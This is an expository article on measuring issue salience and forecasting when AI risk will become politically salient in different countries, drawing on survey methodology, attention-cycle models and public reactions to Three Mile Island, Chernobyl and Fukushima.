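# Forecasting when AI risk becomes politically salient, country by country

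## What political salience is and how surveys measure it

The political salience of an issue is how much people think about it and how much it affects their political choices. Salience is distinct from opinion. Two voters may both want tighter rules on nuclear power, but one may base their vote on the issue while the other hasn't thought about it in years. Parties and governments have more reason to act on the first voter's view.

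People who work on AI policy want to know when AI risk will become salient in this sense, and in which countries first. They usually estimate this by looking at how attention to nuclear power, the ozone layer, climate change and pandemics rose and fell in many countries, and using those histories as base rates (how often, or how fast, past issues reached a given level of attention). That requires a measure of salience that works for both old issues and AI. Pollsters have several, and they give very different numbers. Dennison (2019), in *A review of public issue salience*, also judged that political scientists still underspecify the concept and sometimes use it in contradictory ways.

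### Concern, support for regulation, and attention

Concern is how worried people say they are about an issue when asked about it directly. It can be high while salience is close to zero. In a February 2026 poll for The Economist, YouGov (2026) found that 58% of Americans had little or no trust in AI, and most expected it to reduce the number of jobs. In the same month, Gallup (2026) found that fewer than 0.5% named computers or technology as the country's most important problem. These results are compatible because people can dislike something strongly and still name other problems first.

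Research on climate opinion treats salience and concern as separate variables. *The role of public issue salience* compared them across European countries in six survey rounds from 2008 to 2021, and found that people on the left and right differed more in how serious they thought climate change was when more of the public named it as a top problem. The relationship between salience and concern may therefore change as an issue becomes more salient, which is a reason to be careful about inferring one from the other.

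Support for regulation is also different from salience. Good Authority (2024), a site where political scientists explain their research, notes that majorities of Americans favor gun control and legal immigration reform, but both keep failing in Congress because a smaller group of opponents cares intensely and votes accordingly. Political scientists call such a group an issue public. Majority support for AI rules could likewise last for years without producing any. A committed minority could also move policy while AI still scores 2% in national polls, so a forecast of salience isn't quite a forecast of government action.

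Of these, press and political attention is the easiest to confuse with public salience. In early February 2011 the uprising in Egypt dominated American news, yet it did not make the top ten when Gallup (2011) asked people to name the most important problem. *Political Ideology and Issue Importance* uses the term "contextual salience" for attention from important political actors and "individual salience" for what matters to particular people. Researchers usually have to infer how salient an issue is to elites from indirect signs. In *Measuring Issue Salience*, Epstein and Segal (2000) point out that scholars cannot survey US Supreme Court justices about which cases matter most to them, and that the substitutes they use have serious problems.

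### The survey questions

The standard way to measure salience is the most-important-problem question, which asks people to name, usually in their own words, the most important problem or issue facing the country. Gallup's wording is "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" The company first asked it in 1939 and has asked it every month since 2001 (Gallup 2011). Staff then sort the answers into categories. Respondents may name more than one problem, so the percentages in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table for September 2026 add up to 133%. A score of 10% therefore means that one in ten respondents named the issue, whether or not they also named others.

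Other pollsters let respondents name more problems. In December 2025, the Associated Press and the research organization NORC asked Americans to list up to five problems, facing the United States or the world, that they wanted the government to work on in 2026. In that survey, 12% named the environment or climate (AP-NORC poll, 2025), compared with less than 0.5% in Gallup's poll the next month. Both polls used open-ended questions and national samples.

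In a prompted-list question, people pick issues from a list they are shown. The list reminds them of issues they would not have thought of, and the results depend heavily on which issues it includes, because people can't pick one that is missing.

A third approach is to ask how much an issue matters to the respondent's vote. Rasmussen Reports (2011), for instance, read out ten issues to likely voters and asked how important each was to how they would vote in the next congressional election. This sounds closest to what salience means, but many people call every issue very important, and the answers may not predict behavior. Niemi and Bartels (1985), in *New Measures of Issue Salience*, tested questions of this kind in two American election surveys from 1979 and 1980. If the answers were valid, voters should have given more weight to the issues they rated as important when they chose a candidate.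 But across various question formats, samples and coding schemes, the importance ratings did little or nothing to help explain votes.

### How wording changes the result

Open questions and lists of issues can produce very different results, as two British surveys from October 2026 show. Every month, the polling company Ipsos asks "What would you say is the most important issue facing Britain today?" and then what other important issues people see, without giving them a list. Ipsos' *Seven in ten (70%) Britons expect Labour to increase personal taxes* (2026) reports that 40% named immigration and 30% named inflation in October. Between October 7 and November 1, the Office for National Statistics, the government's statistics agency, gave 3,520 adults a list and let them choose as many issues as they liked. In that survey, 59% chose immigration and 90% chose the cost of living.

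The surveys differ in both the levels and the order of concerns. Immigration leads inflation by ten points in one and trails the cost of living by 31 in the other. Part of the gap probably comes from showing respondents a list, since almost everyone will tick "the cost of living" when they see it. Part may come from the label, because "inflation" is a narrower term. The surveys also cover slightly different ages. These two results alone don't show how much each difference contributes.

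Experiments show that question wording affects how many people name an issue. In *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011) randomly gave 906 Americans one of four open questions in September 2009. When asked the traditional question, about the country today, 1% mentioned global warming or the environment. The share was 7% when the question was about the world today, 14% when it was about the world in the future, and 25% when it asked for the most serious problem the world would face if nothing were done to stop it. Mentions of the economy and unemployment fell from 49% to 10% from the first version to the last. A telephone survey two months later found a similar contrast, with 2% naming the environment under the first wording and 21% under the last.

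Many of the gravest AI risks are global and lie in the future, so the traditional question is very poorly suited to detecting concern about them. That could be a strength, because a problem voters name only when asked to imagine the future may not be affecting their choices now, and politicians respond to current choices. Yeager and colleagues offer some evidence against this view: 76% of their telephone respondents wanted the federal government to put a lot or a great deal of effort into such future problems. But this measures support, which respondents can express without giving anything up.

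### "Important" and "a problem"

The best-known objection to the most-important-problem question, made by the political scientist Christopher Wlezien in *On the Salience of Political Issues* (2003), is that it mixes up how much people care about an issue with how badly the issue is going. A voter who cares a great deal about national defense may never name it if defense is in good shape.

He puts this formally. Let b be the weight that person i gives to issue j (its importance). Let S be what the person wants and Q the policy or outcome they actually get, so that the distance between S and Q is the size of the problem. Then:

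- important problem: IPᵢⱼ = bᵢⱼ × |Sᵢⱼ − Qⱼ|ˣ, where x allows the effect of distance to be nonlinear
- most important problem: MIPᵢ = the issue j for which IPᵢⱼ is largest

If importance and problem each range from 0 to 1 and x is 1, an issue of importance 0.9 that is hardly a problem (0.1) scores 0.09. A trivial issue (0.1) in a terrible state (0.9) gets the same score, so researchers can't distinguish the two from the survey answer. Each person reports only the issue with the largest product, so an issue's survey result also depends on every other issue.

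Wlezien tested how much this matters with Gallup data from 1973 to 2000. He used leading economic indicators to measure the state of the economy and Americans' net dislike of Russia to measure foreign threat. These two series explained about 73% of the variance in economic answers, just under 60% in foreign-affairs answers, and 68% in all the rest. When the economic index worsened by one point, economic mentions rose by about 1.4 percentage points, which was nearly offset by falls of 0.5 in foreign mentions and about 1.0 in other mentions.

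His data are limited to 28 yearly observations from one country and two rough indicators, and he allows that some of the remaining variance may reflect real changes in importance. Still, his main point has held up. Replacing "problem" with "issue", as Ipsos does, barely helps, because Jennings and Wlezien (2011) found in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?* that the two wordings produce very similar answers.

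It can also be unclear whose priorities people are reporting. Johns (2010), in *Measuring issue salience in British elections*, noted that respondents may take the question to be about their own priorities or about the national agenda, and found signs of the national reading in the 2005 British election. In Ipsos data that van Teutem charted, 32% of Britons called immigration a top issue for the country, while 4% called it a top issue for themselves.

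When surveys ask people to name the most important problem, AI's score depends heavily on things unrelated to AI. Most people name only one or two problems, so an issue that worries most of the population can still score 1% if nearly everyone ranks it sixth. A recession could lower AI's score without anyone becoming less worried about AI, or raise it if people blame AI for the recession.

### What a forecast has to fix in advance

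A threshold crossing is the first time an issue reaches a fixed level in a survey, such as 10% of respondents naming it in a most-important-problem question. A forecast of a crossing has to specify the country, the exact question, the threshold and the date beforehand, because otherwise almost any outcome can count as a success.

The threshold means little unless we know which survey question it applies to. The table below counts the named categories that cleared each threshold in Gallup's September 2026 survey and in Ipsos' *Issues Index* (2026) for January. The Ipsos index reports people's first answers separately from all their answers.

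| Survey | Issues at 5% or more | Issues at 10% or more | Score of the fifth-ranked issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, United States, September 2026 | 5 | 4 | 7% |
| Ipsos, Britain, January 2026, first answer only | 6 | 2 | 6% |
| Ipsos, Britain, January 2026, all answers | 16 | 9 | 23% |

A score of 10% would put AI level with immigration in the United States. In Britain, counting all answers, it would put AI just behind taxation, and AI would need more than 20% to enter the top five. On the ONS list, industrial action scores 10%, even though the issue has largely faded. Comparing countries therefore requires asking the same question everywhere, which is rare. Gallup asked about 1,000 people in each of 107 countries one open question in 2025, as Axios reported in *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026), but Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem*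 (2026) sorts the answers into only 12 broad categories.

Random sampling noise can also push a poll over a threshold when opinion hasn't changed. Suppose AI's true level stays at 9% and a pollster interviews 1,000 people a month. With simple random sampling, each poll has about a one-in-seven chance of showing 10% or more, so the chance of at least one such reading within a year is above 80%. Averaging four months of polls cuts the chance for any single reading to between 1% and 2%. A question on the prediction market Manifold, *What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement*, used a four-month average of Gallup's category. Its rules also covered the possibility that Gallup would create a new category for AI. The two figures would be added if no respondent could be in both categories, and otherwise the larger would be used. Such a rule is useful because pollsters do redraw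 their categories. Before 2001, Gallup counted the budget deficit together with the federal budget in general, which makes the long-term trend hard to read. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* sets the date at January 2028.

### What "AI risk" covers

"AI risk" may refer to lost jobs, harm to children who use chatbots, misuse by criminals or governments, or loss of human control over AI systems. Survey respondents also have other worries about AI. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a US poll from early 2026 in which 29% said higher electricity costs were their biggest concern, 24% said blackouts and 21% said job losses. In the University of South Carolina's *AI Global Public Opinion Tracker* (2025), 44% of Americans expected AI to increase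 false or misleading information.

Most-important-problem surveys record almost none of this detail. Gallup's category is "Advancement of computers/technology", and Ipsos's is "AI / Technology", which stood at 2% in January 2026. Ipsos lists unemployment and social media separately, so a person who says "AI is taking our jobs" might be counted under either technology or unemployment, depending on the coder. The technology count could therefore miss a good deal of anxiety about AI. It could also overstate concern about losing control of AI, for example if power bills drove a jump to 10%. Using these surveys to forecast concern about loss of control requires a separate estimate of how the total divides among different worries, and for most countries no regular survey supplies one.

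## How public attention to an issue rises and falls

Forecasting when AI risk will cross a salience threshold requires some view of how issues gain attention and how long they keep it. Social scientists have proposed several models, some of which describe only an order of events. Others include a formula, but its parameters are hard to estimate before attention has risen.

### The issue-attention cycle

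The best-known model comes from the economist Anthony Downs. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that Americans rarely keep their attention on one domestic problem for long, even if nobody has solved it. He thought attention to such problems moves through five stages, almost always in this order:

1. **Pre-problem.** The harm exists and some experts or interest groups are alarmed, but the public pays little attention. Conditions are usually worse now than they will be when the public takes notice.
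2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** Dramatic events, such as the urban riots of 1965 to 1967, alert the public. People also become confident that the country can fix the problem quickly.
3. **Realizing the cost.** People learn that a solution would be expensive and would take benefits away from someone, often from millions. Cars cause smog, for example, but their owners value the mobility.
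4. **Gradual decline.** Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and avoid the subject, and others get bored. By then another issue is usually entering stage two.
5. **Post-problem.** The issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals, but the agencies and programs that government created at the peak usually survive.

In Downs's issue-attention cycle, the stages come in a fixed order but vary in length from issue to issue, so the cycle can't give a forecaster a date. Downs also claims that issues that have been through the cycle get more attention on average than those the public hasn't discovered yet. If he is right, a second rise in attention should come more easily than a first, and a forecaster who counts revivals of old issues together with first rises will overestimate how quickly a new issue gains attention.

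Downs expected only some problems to follow this path, generally those with three features. They hurt a minority, usually under 15% of the population by his estimate for ills such as poverty, crime and unemployment. The arrangements that cause the harm also benefit a majority or a powerful minority. And the problem isn't exciting in itself, or no longer is, as when television networks stopped showing riots every night. The model doesn't cover a problem that directly hurts most people, so it gives no reason to expect the public to lose interest if a large share of workers lost their jobs to AI.

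Downs's condition about excitement is close to circular, since the easiest way to tell that a problem has become dull is that people have stopped paying attention to it. Peters and Hogwood (1985) point out in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* that Downs also leaves unclear whether the public realizes the cost before or after government acts. If government acts first, the surge of interest has already produced agencies that will outlast it by the time the public realizes the cost.

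### Tests of the cycle

Peters and Hogwood looked for the cycle in the structure of the US federal government. They coded 2,071 events between 1933 and 1982 in which the government created, replaced or abolished an organization, and sorted them by policy area and decade. Almost every area had a clear peak decade. The share of an area's activity that fell in its peak decade ranged from 29% for natural resources to 67% for the environment.

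This is fairly weak evidence for a cycle, because any series has a highest decade, and an even spread over five decades would put 20% in each. Their evidence that attention doesn't fall all the way back is more interesting. In five areas they treated as peaking in the 1940s or 1960s, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak than before it. But housing, which also peaked in the 1940s and isn't among those five, was no busier per decade afterward by their own figures. They also thought that issues driven by wars and energy crises follow a different course, since the Second World War could not fade because people got bored with it.

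Polls from the 1970s show that the environment became less salient, as Downs predicted, but that public support for protecting it held up. Resources for the Future, an American research institute, reviewed a decade of surveys and found that pollution had largely disappeared from the problems people named in open questions.

Downs was describing Americans, and he attributed part of the cycle to their belief that every problem has a solution. Brossard, Shanahan and McComas (2004) compared newspaper coverage of global warming in France and the United States from 1987 to 1997. The cycle was apparent in the American coverage and much less visible in the French. French reporters tied their stories more closely to events, wrote more about international relations and presented a narrower range of views, while American reporters emphasized conflict between scientists and politicians. Continuing conflict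 may give journalists something to write about between summits, which would help explain the difference in coverage over time.

A comparison of newspaper coverage of one issue in two countries can't establish a general rule or show what the public thought. It still casts doubt on applying the shape or length of an American cycle to France. Even within the United States, Downs's five stages are hard to find exactly as he described them. *Constructing climate change*, a content analysis of a decade of climate coverage in five national newspapers, identified only three phases.

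A larger comparison, *Media Attention for Climate Change around the World* (Schmidt, Ivanova and Schäfer, 2013), supports the same conclusion. It measured the share of each newspaper's articles that mentioned climate change, using 37 leading papers from 27 countries between 1996 and 2010. Coverage peaked around UN climate summits and then subsided, as an attention cycle would suggest, but it didn't return to its old level. In most countries the share was around or below 0.2% in the 1990s, and it stayed clearly higher from late 2006 until the end of 2009.

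Growth in climate change coverage varied greatly by country. Between 1997–2000 and 2006–2009, coverage grew by a factor of 2.9 in India, 10.5 in Australia and 16.4 in Indonesia, and by a factor of 4 to 8 in most countries. Being close to an event also mattered. During the 2007 summit in Bali, Indonesian coverage was 3.2 times its level in the surrounding months, compared with an average of 1.4 times in the other countries. A base rate that pools all 27 countries would therefore hide most of the differences that a country-by-country forecast is meant to capture.

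### Competition for limited room

Downs explains the decline in attention mainly by people's psychology. The sociologists Hilgartner and Bosk (1988), in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, look instead at the places where problems compete for attention, such as newspapers, television, parliaments, courts and campaign groups. Each has what they call a carrying capacity. A newspaper has a fixed number of pages, and a parliament has a fixed number of sitting days. Members of the public also have limited time and limited compassion for other people's troubles.

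Their account of how an issue rises goes roughly like this:

- Many groups promote problems at once, and editors and politicians select among them, favoring drama and novelty.
- A problem that succeeds in one place gets picked up in others. A hearing produces news stories, and the stories prompt more hearings, so attention can grow quickly.
- Growth stops when room runs out, when rivals push in or when the people promoting the problem can't keep supplying new drama.

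As a result, a few problems get a great deal of attention, a larger number get some because professionals and activists keep raising them, and most get little. Gallup's monthly results follow much the same pattern.

In this model, how long attention lasts depends on what else is in the news, though the model doesn't give a duration either. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that the financial and debt crisis, along with frustration at the failure of the Copenhagen summit, may partly explain why climate coverage slipped after 2009. A forecast for one issue therefore needs assumptions about others, such as the chance of a recession or a war before the target date. Hilgartner and Bosk also expect attention to come in waves, because a problem that has faded can return when the people who promote it redefine it to get it back onto the agenda.

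### From news coverage to public attention: the S-curve

In *The Threshold of Public Attention* (1990), the communication scholar W. Russell Neuman compared how much coverage ten issues received in the United States with the share of Americans who named each one as the most important problem. He fitted S-shaped curves to the relationship, reasoning that a few stories change very little, that beyond a certain volume each extra story leads many more people to name the issue, and that eventually almost everyone who will ever name it already does. The curves differed from issue to issue.

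The standard S-shaped curve is the logistic function:

A(n) = L / (1 + e^(−k(n − m)))

Here A is the percentage of people who name the issue and n is the amount of coverage, for example stories per month. The other three letters are parameters:

- L is the ceiling, the highest percentage the issue can reach however much coverage it gets.
- m is the midpoint, the amount of coverage at which A is half of L. The curve is steepest there.
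- k is the steepness. At the midpoint, one more story adds k × L / 4 percentage points.

Two invented issues, X and Y, both have k = 0.05. X has a ceiling of 40% and a midpoint of 100 stories a month, and Y has a ceiling of 8% and a midpoint of 68.

| Stories per month | Issue X | Issue Y |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 40 | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| 60 | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| 80 | 10.8% | 5.2% |
| 100 | 20.0% | 6.7% |
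| 140 | 35.2% | 7.8% |

For issue X, going from 20 to 40 stories a month adds about one percentage point, and going from 80 to 100 adds about nine. Rearranging the formula gives the coverage n at which an issue reaches a given level A: n = m − (1/k) × ln(L/A − 1). Issue X reaches 10% at about 78 stories a month, and issue Y never reaches it.

Suppose a forecaster has data only up to 40 stories a month. At 40 stories, the two issues differ by 0.3 points, which is less than the sampling error of a poll of 1,000 people. So the polling history of an issue that has always scored 1% or 2% gives almost no information about its ceiling, and forecasters have to estimate the ceiling from other issues. This is a good reason to use a reference class, a set of past cases treated as similar enough to supply a base rate. It is also why the choice of cases affects the forecast so much.

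The formula also can't predict when attention will rise or fall without a forecast of coverage, because it calculates the level of attention from the volume of coverage.

### How fast attention fades

After a peak, the simplest assumption is exponential decay, in which attention loses the same fraction of its remaining excess in every period:

A(t) = B + (P − B) × e^(−λt)

P is the peak, B is the baseline that attention eventually settles to, t is the time since the peak and λ (lambda) is the decay rate. The half-life, the time the excess above the baseline takes to halve, is ln 2 / λ, or about 0.693 / λ.

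Suppose an issue peaks at 24%, its baseline is 4% and its excess over the baseline has a half-life of three months, so λ is about 0.23 per month. The excess is 20 points at the peak. The issue falls to 14% after three months, 9% after six and about 5% after a year. It drops below 10% a little over five months after the peak.

If attention jumps to its peak at once and then decays this way, an annual survey whose date is unrelated to the event will, more than half the time, miss the period when attention is above 10%. A country with monthly polls will then appear to cross the threshold more often than one with annual polls, even if public attention was identical in both.

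The half-life also depends on the assumed baseline. If two polls taken four months apart show 24% and then 12%, a baseline of 4% implies a half-life of three months and a forecast of about 5% a year after the peak. A baseline of zero implies a half-life of four months and a forecast of 3%. The baseline is usually harder to estimate, since it may have moved, as it did for climate coverage after 2006. New events can also interrupt the decline.

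### Focusing events

Attention has to come from somewhere, and researchers most often look at events, news coverage and cues from prominent people.

A focusing event is a sudden, harmful and widely reported event that draws public and official attention to an issue. John Kingdon introduced the term in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) and applied it loosely to disasters, symbols that catch on and even policymakers' personal experiences. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) argues for limiting the term to events that happen at a particular time and place. Birkland had earlier defined a potential focusing event as one that is rare and harmful, affects a specific community, and becomes known to elites and the public at the same time.

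The word "potential" matters because Birkland concedes that nobody can know how much an event focused attention until its effects have shown up. He has looked for effects over the following two years, though for some events they come and go much faster. The denominator of a base rate should therefore include all the rare and harmful events that the public forgot in a week. A list of famous disasters contains only events that did focus attention, so relying on it would make every new accident look like a turning point.

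Whether an event draws public attention depends on more than its size. In Birkland's view, the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill shocked Americans partly because it happened in Alaska, which they thought of as pristine, and partly because television could by then broadcast live from the site. The same spill in an industrial harbor might have been seen as just more pollution. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia article on focusing events, likewise notes that their effects differ over time and between policy areas.

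Planned events can matter more than disasters. In time-series analyses of Australia, Germany and India, Schmidt and colleagues found that UN climate conferences raised coverage of climate change in all three countries, while extreme weather did so only in Germany. Summits don't meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event because their participants plan them. But they are much easier to forecast than disasters, since their dates are known in advance.

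### News coverage, and which way influence runs

The modern study of news agenda-setting began with McCombs and Shaw (1972). During the 1968 presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what the key issues were. They then compared how the voters ranked the issues with how much coverage each issue got in the voters' news sources, and the two rankings matched almost perfectly. From this they theorized that news influences which issues people think about more than it influences their opinions on those issues.

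A correlation like this doesn't show that news moved the voters. Editors may have been following their audience, or both may have been responding to the same events. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982), in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News*, called the earlier evidence mixed and ran experiments to settle the direction of causation. They edited real newscasts so that some participants saw more stories about a particular problem over several days. Because the researchers decided who saw what, the audience's prior interest couldn't explain the result. The extra stories generally made participants rate the problem as more important, except for inflation, which they already considered very serious.

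News influences the public, at least over a few days and among people who are watching it. The public also influences the news, and politicians influence both. According to Schmidt and colleagues' review of earlier work, media effects on politics are clearest for issues that people don't experience directly, such as environmental problems. Studies of Canada and Belgium found that environmental coverage moved the political agenda. Between 1996 and 2006, an extra story seems to have had more effect on congressional attention during a sudden surge of coverage than at other times.

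News coverage is a useful leading indicator, but forecasters can't simply treat it as an independent cause in the S-curve. If rising public interest is producing some of the coverage, the fitted curve will overstate the effect a given number of stories would have on their own.

### Elite cues

An elite cue is a signal from politicians, parties, experts or other prominent people that an issue matters or about which side to take. *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), by the political scientist John Zaller, gives the standard account of how these cues work. In his account, people who follow politics closely receive more messages. People reject messages that clash with their existing loyalties if they know enough to notice the clash. When polled, they answer from whatever considerations come to mind first.

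Answers to an open survey question will depend heavily on recent messages, so a week of speeches can move them. When elites take up an issue and agree on it, attentive citizens of all parties move toward the shared position, but when elites split, attentive citizens follow their own side and opinion polarizes. Zaller's main example is the Vietnam War, which well-informed Americans tended to support while leaders were united but disagreed about once leaders had divided. Conflict can also keep an issue in the news, as the American climate coverage suggests, so a partisan split might raise salience while making agreement on policy harder.

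*What Moves Public Opinion?* (Page, Shapiro and Dempsey, 1987) compared the content of US network television news with changes in Americans' policy preferences from one survey to the next. News commentators and experts had a strong effect, moving opinion toward the positions they took. Presidents tended to do the same only when they were popular, and interest groups tended to push opinion away from their positions. A warning about AI from scientists might therefore raise the issue's salience more than one from an advocacy group, but this is a guess, because the study measured which policies people preferred, not how much the issue mattered to them.

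Wang and colleagues (2025) modeled climate opinion in US counties from 1990 to 2024 and found that social pressure shaped it much more than media did. The study covers opinion rather than salience, but if salience spreads the same way, national coverage would be a poor guide to when different places start to care about an issue.

### Why attention alone rarely produces a law

Kingdon, who interviewed people working on health and transportation policy in the United States, described policymaking as three streams that run largely independently. In the problem stream, people notice that something is wrong, through a statistic such as the unemployment rate or through an event. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, often for years before anyone wants them. The political stream includes elections, the national mood and who holds office. Major change becomes possible when the three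 streams meet, at moments Kingdon called policy windows. Someone also has to join the streams, and Kingdon called the people who try to do this policy entrepreneurs.

High salience fills only the problem stream and perhaps part of the political one. Without a worked-out proposal, or with hostile politicians in charge, the policy window closes and nothing passes. Birkland finds that a focusing event can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but doesn't guarantee any change. He describes how supporters of a proposal rush to attach it to the event, while opponents try to delay until people's alarm gives way to concern about what a solution would require of them, which is Downs's third stage. Delay is a sensible strategy if attention halves every few months.

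Over longer periods, government does seem to follow public attention. Peters and Hogwood compared their record of federal reorganizations with 79 Gallup polls from 1935 to 1981 that asked about the most important problem. Reorganization peaked in the same decade as public concern in seven of twelve policy areas, and in the following decade in four. It peaked before public concern only in social welfare. Because the data are grouped by decade, they can't show whether a response took six months or nine years.

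## How accidents moved opinion on nuclear power in different countries

Reactor accidents are closer to an experiment than any other focusing event. The three best known, in 1979, 1986 and 2011, have exact dates, and the news reached dozens of countries almost at once. If opposition to nuclear power then rose by 30 points in one country and by six in another, the accident alone can't explain the difference.

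Pollsters usually asked whether people favored or opposed nuclear power, and seldom whether it was one of the country's most important problems, so most of the available numbers measure support rather than salience. To measure salience, researchers have to rely on newspaper coverage, protests and party conflict, and few countries have good data over time on any of these.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

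On March 28, 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but the accident dominated American news.

The Three Mile Island accident moved American opinion less than its reputation suggests. Renn, in *Public responses to Chernobyl*, reports that opposition to a plant in the respondent's own neighborhood rose from 45% in 1976 to 60% in 1979. Most of that rise seems to have come before the accident. According to Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, a Harris poll had already found a sharp turn against local plants about six months before the accident. CBS News and The New York Times repeated the question shortly after it and found almost no further change.

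Both sympathy and lack of sympathy for the antinuclear movement rose slightly. More people had taken a side, which is closer to a rise in salience than to a shift in the balance of opinion. *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe* (Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues, 2018) reviews the research on this period and concludes that the accident reinforced a decline in support for nuclear power that had begun in the mid-1970s.

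In West Germany, France, Britain and most of Scandinavia, Renn found only a short spell of extra opposition. Within a year, support had returned to its old level or risen above it, in West Germany partly because the Iran crisis of 1979 had made people worry about oil. In Spain and Italy, where many people had no settled view of nuclear power, opinion turned skeptical and stayed that way. Renn suggests that supporters who have already committed themselves can dismiss bad news, as if inoculated against it, while undecided people use it to choose a side.

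Nuclear power dominated Swedish politics in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, even though favorable opinion of it rose, according to work by the sociologist James Jasper that Bauer and colleagues cite. Swedish politicians were already divided over the issue. Thorbjörn Fälldin had become prime minister in 1976 after campaigning against reactors, and his coalition had collapsed over nuclear power in 1978. The accident gave politicians a reason to settle the dispute, and within days the Social Democrats dropped their resistance to a referendum. In March 1980, Swedes voted on three options, all of which involved eventually giup nuclear power, and parliament then set 2010 as the end date.

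### Chernobyl, 1986

On April 26, 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded and spread fallout across Europe. Hohenemser and Renn (1988), in *Shifting Public Perceptions of Nuclear Risk*, compared polls from before the accident, just after it and a year later. They also asked whether opinion had moved more in countries that received more radiation.

The table compares the rise in opposition with the US Department of Energy's estimate of the average extra radiation dose per person over 50 years. The West German and British rises come from Renn's separate paper and are based on differently worded questions, and the West German starting point dates from 1982.

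| Country | Rise in opposition (percentage points) | Average 50-year dose (millisieverts) |
|---|---|---|
| Yugoslavia | 36 | 3.5 |
| Finland | about 30 | 0.83 |
| Greece | about 30 | 0.48 |
| West Germany | 23 | 0.95 |
| Britain | 22 | 0.26 |
| France | 12 | 0.22 |
| United States | 6 | 0.004 |

Hohenemser and Renn found a statistically significant link between dose and opinion, with a lot of scatter, and concluded that the public had responded in a surprisingly rational way. That seems generous, because even in Poland, one of the worst-hit countries, they estimated the average person's added risk of dying of cancer at 4 to 8 in 100,000, against about 1 in 5 from other causes. Most people also didn't claim to be afraid for themselves. In a West German survey that Renn describes, only 15% were convinced that the fallout would harm their health, but more than 70% wanted to ban nuclear power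 or at least freeze it. Opinion moved as much in Greece as in Finland, on little more than half the dose. Renn's inoculation idea helps explain this, because many Greeks had been undecided.

Researchers disagree about how much of the shift in opinion lasted. *The Impact of Nuclear Accidents on Attitudes Toward Nuclear Energy* (De Boer and Catsburg, 1988) is the usual source for the claim that opinion rebounds after an accident. But Hohenemser and Renn found that a year after Chernobyl, opposition hadn't returned to its pre-accident level in any country. In West Germany, support had recovered nearly 10 of the 23 points it had lost. In Yugoslavia, opposition was 36 points above its pre-accident level after three months and still 24 points above after a year.

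If opinion in both countries was returning to its starting level, both sets of figures imply that the shift had a half-life of about 15 months. This estimate is rough because it relies on two readings per country and an assumed baseline. Bauer and colleagues interpret the European studies as showing that support rebounded to its long-term trend, which lay below the level before Chernobyl. If so, part of the loss was permanent.

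French support for nuclear power did not rebound after Chernobyl. Renn had expected the accident to have little long-run effect on attitudes in France, Britain, Spain, Ireland and the United States, because people there had firm views and had received little fallout. *A Campaign Effect* (Brouard, Gougou and colleagues, 2013) combined 302 poll results from 24 questions into a single index of French support. The index fell by 19 points in the months and years after Chernobyl, to around 40% by 1990. Renn's theory was reasonable and fitted the first year of data, but it gave the wrong forecast for France, one of the most important countries.

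A Dutch study that interviewed the same people before and after Chernobyl suggests how an accident might have a lasting effect on opinion. Verplanken (1989), in *Beliefs, Attitudes, and Intentions toward Nuclear Energy before and after Chernobyl*, found that people's estimates of the benefits of nuclear power didn't change at first but declined later. Their attitudes also became more closely tied to how likely they thought a catastrophe was, and this was still true after the news had faded.

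### Fukushima, 2011: one survey, 47 countries

On March 11, 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. For its *Global Snap Poll on Tsunami in Japan* (2011), WIN-Gallup International asked people in 47 countries about nuclear power between March 21 and April 10. The magazine Together reported that worldwide support fell from 57% before the accident to 49% after it, while opposition rose from 32% to 43%.

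The interviewers had not surveyed people before the accident. Afterward, they asked for people's current view, then whether they had heard about the earthquake and the radiation leak, and then what they had thought before. That order encourages people to exaggerate how much their views have changed. Bauer and colleagues compared the answers with polls from before and after the accident and concluded that people had overstated their shift.

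Latré, Perko and Thijssen (2017), in *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident*, reanalyzed the survey with 23,331 respondents in 41 countries. They left out Japan, where the accident happened, and Morocco, where support for nuclear power had supposedly risen by 20%. In this sample support fell from 51% to 46.5%. It dropped by 19 points in Iraq, 15 in Bangladesh, 14 in China, 12 in South Korea and one in Colombia, and did not change in Spain. The survey didn't cover Britain or Sweden.

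Three studies reached very different conclusions about which features of a country predicted a larger fall in public acceptance of nuclear power after Fukushima. Kim, Kim and Kim (2013), in *Effect of the Fukushima nuclear disaster on global public acceptance*, were the first to study this question with the WIN-Gallup data. Latré and colleagues tested their results using the same data and a different model. Bauer and colleagues used an archive of ordinary opinion polls instead.

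| | Kim, Kim and Kim | Latré and colleagues | Bauer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | WIN-Gallup, 42 countries | WIN-Gallup, 41 countries | Poll archive, 28 countries |
| Distance from Japan | Larger fall farther away | Larger fall nearby | No significant effect |
| Nuclear share of electricity | Higher share, smaller fall | No effect | No significant effect, but a smaller fall in countries with reactors |
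| Press freedom | Larger fall where governments controlled the press | No direct effect | Smaller fall where governments controlled the press |

Small choices produced these differences. Latré and colleagues used a multilevel model, which groups respondents by country instead of treating them as thousands of independent cases. They criticize Kim, Kim and Kim for including distance only in combination with other variables. The results also depended on which countries were included. Kim, Kim and Kim had kept Morocco and dropped Germany. When Latré and colleagues removed China, Hong Kong, South Korea and Vietnam, their own distance effect disappeared.

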